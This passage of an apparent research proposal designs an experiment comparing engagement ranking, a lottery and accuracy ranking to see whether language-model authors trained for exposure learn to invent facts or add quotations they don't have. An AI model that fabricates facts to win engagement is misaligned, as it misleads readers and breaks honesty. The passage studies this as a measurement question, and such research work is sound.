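- Engagement ranking, where posts with more reactions get more exposures.
- A lottery, which distributes exposures as unequally as the engagement ranker but assigns them to posts at random.
- Accuracy ranking, which uses a fact-checking model that plays no part in measuring the results.

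The lottery separates the effect of rewarding engagement from the effect of inequality. If authors became equally dishonest under the lottery and the engagement ranker, the ranker's preference for engaging posts could not be the cause. Running the experiment both with authors that learn only from winners and with authors that learn in proportion to engagement would show how much the result depends on the training method.

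After training, researchers should have every author write for every ranker. Suppose an author trained under engagement ranking invents facts in 8% of its posts, and one trained under equal exposure does so in 5%. The 3-point difference is the effect of ranking on what authors write. If the posts with invented facts then get 20% of exposures under the engagement ranker and 2% under the accuracy ranker, the 18-point gap is the effect on what readers see. Researchers should also measure response rates under equal exposure before any training. They could then use the Price equation to predict whether harm will rise or fall. A wrong prediction would suggest that authors are changing for reasons other than selection, such as pressure to add quotations they don't have.

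The test would have to be larger than El and Zou's. With about 1,000 posts per author, a rise in invented facts from 5% to 7% would be hard to distinguish from chance, and a ranker's effect could easily be that small. Several thousand posts and several training runs per condition would be safer, especially because the results for El and Zou's untrained Qwen model varied so much between tests.
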